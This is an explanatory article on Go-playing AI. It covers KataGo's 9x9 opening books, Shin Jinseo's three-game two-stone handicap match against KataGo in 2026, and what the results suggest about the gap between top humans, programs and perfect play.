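On 9 × 9, Black seems to win by 7 points before komi under area scoring and by 6 under Japanese rules, according to KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*. Four first moves appear to reach that result: the centre point, two kinds of point close to it, and the 3-5 point, which is on the third line from one edge and the fifth from another. A perfect player would have no reason to avoid the 3-5 point, but strong programs almost never play it, probably because Black then needs more precise moves to get the same result.

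A fifth move, the 3-4 point, has been much harder to judge. KataGo's earlier networks rated it poorly, but a search of hundreds of millions of visits couldn't show that it loses. Black survived through one narrow line, and in some variations won after move 70 by one or two ko threats. The specially trained network then found a new reply for White that seems to win. KataGo Opening Books still calls this conclusion far from certain and says the books almost certainly contain deep mistakes elsewhere.

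The 2026 version of the books, which holds about 70% more data than the 2024 version, can be used to look for such mistakes. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the great majority of opening lines that looked like draws still do, and most of the weaker moves now look more clearly lost. Some evaluations changed substantially, and one move that had looked bad now looks like a possible draw. Others reversed from a win to a loss, but all of these seem to be fairly deep in the tree. The update reports no known case of the new analysis refuting a major opening.

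The main lines therefore seem reliable, but agreement between the versions does not prove them correct. Both versions depend on KataGo's evaluations, so they could share a mistake that further search has not yet found. The books also contain only millions of positions, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^38 legal positions on a 9 × 9 board.

### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Estimates of the head start's value range from about 17 to 18.5 points.

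Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to an automatically generated brief, DoNews's *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* (2026). That is far less hardware than DeepMind used for AlphaGo's first matches, but still powerful for running KataGo.

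| Game | Date | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points |

No published account appears to name the network KataGo used, so it is unclear whether it was the highest-rated one, from April 2026, or one of the new transformers. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, calls the program the highest-specification Go AI in existence, but that could refer to the hardware.

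In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse said Shin did not use the cyclic attack or any other known exploit. He thought Shin could have tried one, but that it would have been a "lame" way to win.

In the first game, KataGo's first move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corners, three spaces away and high on the board. Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him rather than look for the best moves. He became too defensive, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. Shin had planned to win all three games, but he told reporters that after this one he thought it would be hard to win even once.

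For the second game, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He chose the flying dagger, the long opening sequence that fills much of the board and that KataGo had once misjudged. Morse thinks that KataGo rated the sequence as difficult for its opponent. But Shin had studied the answers with KataGo and memorized them. A complicated fight followed anyway, and Shin said that at one point he thought he was losing. He won after almost five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls this the first official win over KataGo by a professional.

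In the third game Shin avoided almost all fighting and took solid territory. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a large area of influence at the top and in the centre. He turned this influence into territory and secured the win early, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that Shin said afterwards he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI.

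### KataGo's handicap settings

KataGo has a mode for games against weaker players. In a forum post, David Wu, posting as lightvector, described how he trained it. Two copies of KataGo play each other with different numbers of playouts, and the copy with more learns how to beat the one with fewer. In handicap games, KataGo stopped invading all four corners at the start, though it still tended to do so in even games. Wu wondered whether these invasions settle the position too quickly and make the game easier for the weaker side.

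According to Morse, this mode was switched off against Shin, so KataGo played as if its opponent were as strong as itself. He thinks more aggressive settings might have won the second game. The settings in game 1 remain a little uncertain, because KataGo's strange opening move first led Morse to assume the mode was on. KataGo's search has some randomness, but he considers it extremely unlikely that normal settings would produce that move.

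### What the result measures

Shin won his series against KataGo with a large head start, so the match does not show that he is as strong as KataGo. PC Gamer left out this handicap in a September 2026 headline that called him the first person to win a series against an advanced Go engine.

The final scores give an idea of the difference in points. Each move either keeps the value of the position under perfect play or gives up some points. If S is Black's lead at the start under perfect play, and b and w are the points that Black and White give up during the game, then

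Black's final lead = S − b + w.

With S = 18.5, Shin gave up 14 more points than KataGo in game 2 and 7 more in game 3. The game 3 difference averages about 0.06 points for each of his roughly 110 moves. He lost some of those points on purpose by choosing simpler positions that made his lead easier to protect. He resigned game 1, so it has no final score.

If Shin had given up the same number of points in even games, he would have lost all three. He would probably have played differently without a lead to protect, so this is only a rough guide.

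The formula gives only the difference between b and w. For example, if KataGo gave up 5 points in game 3, Shin gave up 12. We therefore can't tell from the match how close either player came to perfect play. The starting lead of 18.5 points is also a program's estimate, not a proven value.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If p is Shin's chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three is

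3p² − 2p³.

This is 50% when p is 0.5, and still 5% when p is about 0.14. The result alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Shin is a slight favourite with two stones or usually loses.

Other games suggest that two stones are not enough for most professionals. According to Morse, FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games at that handicap when each side has one minute per move. Yoonyoung Kim, a Korean professional, recorded a series of games against an earlier KataGo, mostly with three stones, and lost them all, according to the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*.

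In April 2026, an event called BlueSpot tested another program against professionals at higher handicaps. According to xela (2026), in *Code Name*, the professionals lost one game at three stones, on time, and won one at four. They won one of three games at five stones and both games at six. Each player had only five minutes and a few 30-second periods. Players in the thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* thought the professionals had made amateur mistakes in two of the losses, and that the loss on time might have been a technical problem. Shin had much more time and is much stronger than most professionals, so his result may not apply to others.

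### Guesses about a perfect player

Before AlphaGo, professionals sometimes guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. A contributor to xela's thread recalls, without giving a source, what Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, said about this. He thought the result would be uncertain with two stones, was quite sure he would win with three, and would bet his life on winning with four. Another contributor recalls professionals who said they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four.

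Morse thinks KataGo is less than one full stone (about 14 points) from perfect play, and probably within 7 or 8 points. He bases this on KataGo's games against itself and other top programs, which are extremely close and in which the mistakes he can find often lose only about a tenth of a point.

On this view, the old guesses were fairly accurate. Two handicap stones give Black one and a half extra moves, because White then moves first. If Shin is roughly even with KataGo at that handicap and a perfect player is at most one more move ahead, Shin would need at most a three-stone handicap against perfect play, which is worth two and a half extra moves.

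But close games between similar programs are weak evidence that both are nearly perfect, because neither will punish a mistake they share. The endgame experiments also found errors that more search did not remove. Morse accepts that KataGo still misjudges many patterns. His estimate assumes a perfect opponent who does not know in advance which mistakes KataGo will make.

The idea of a perfect player who gives a handicap is also somewhat ambiguous. With two extra stones, Black wins under perfect play, whatever White plays. A White player trying to lose by as little as possible would choose different moves from one setting traps for a particular human. The trap-setter might beat Shin at a larger handicap, just as an adversary can beat KataGo without playing well in general. Handicap stones measure the gap between two players in the games they play, which need not match their distance from perfect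 play.

### What people have learned from the programs

Shin's preparation for game 2 shows how studying with KataGo can reduce the gap. He could repeat a long sequence of nearly perfect moves without working it out at the board, which left him fewer decisions in which he could lose points. Morse says that for most openings, professionals now rely less on memorised sequences and more on principles learned from AI analysis.

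He thinks the remaining gap is mainly in judgement. In his opinion, Shin read out sequences of moves slightly better than KataGo in all three games. But Shin might correctly read two sequences, one leaving him ahead by about 7 points and the other by about 8 or 9, and be unable to tell which is better. KataGo evaluates such positions much more accurately. Most of its gains against people come from many choices of this kind, each worth a fraction of a point.

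Professionals sometimes disagree with KataGo's evaluations. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin has sometimes called the program's preferred move an error and recommended another. Nobody has measured how often he is right, or how much of his strength comes from training with programs.

According to Morse, the sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and next time they may let KataGo think during its opponent's turns and use its handicap mode. Shin has said he would like to try again from a less favourable starting position.
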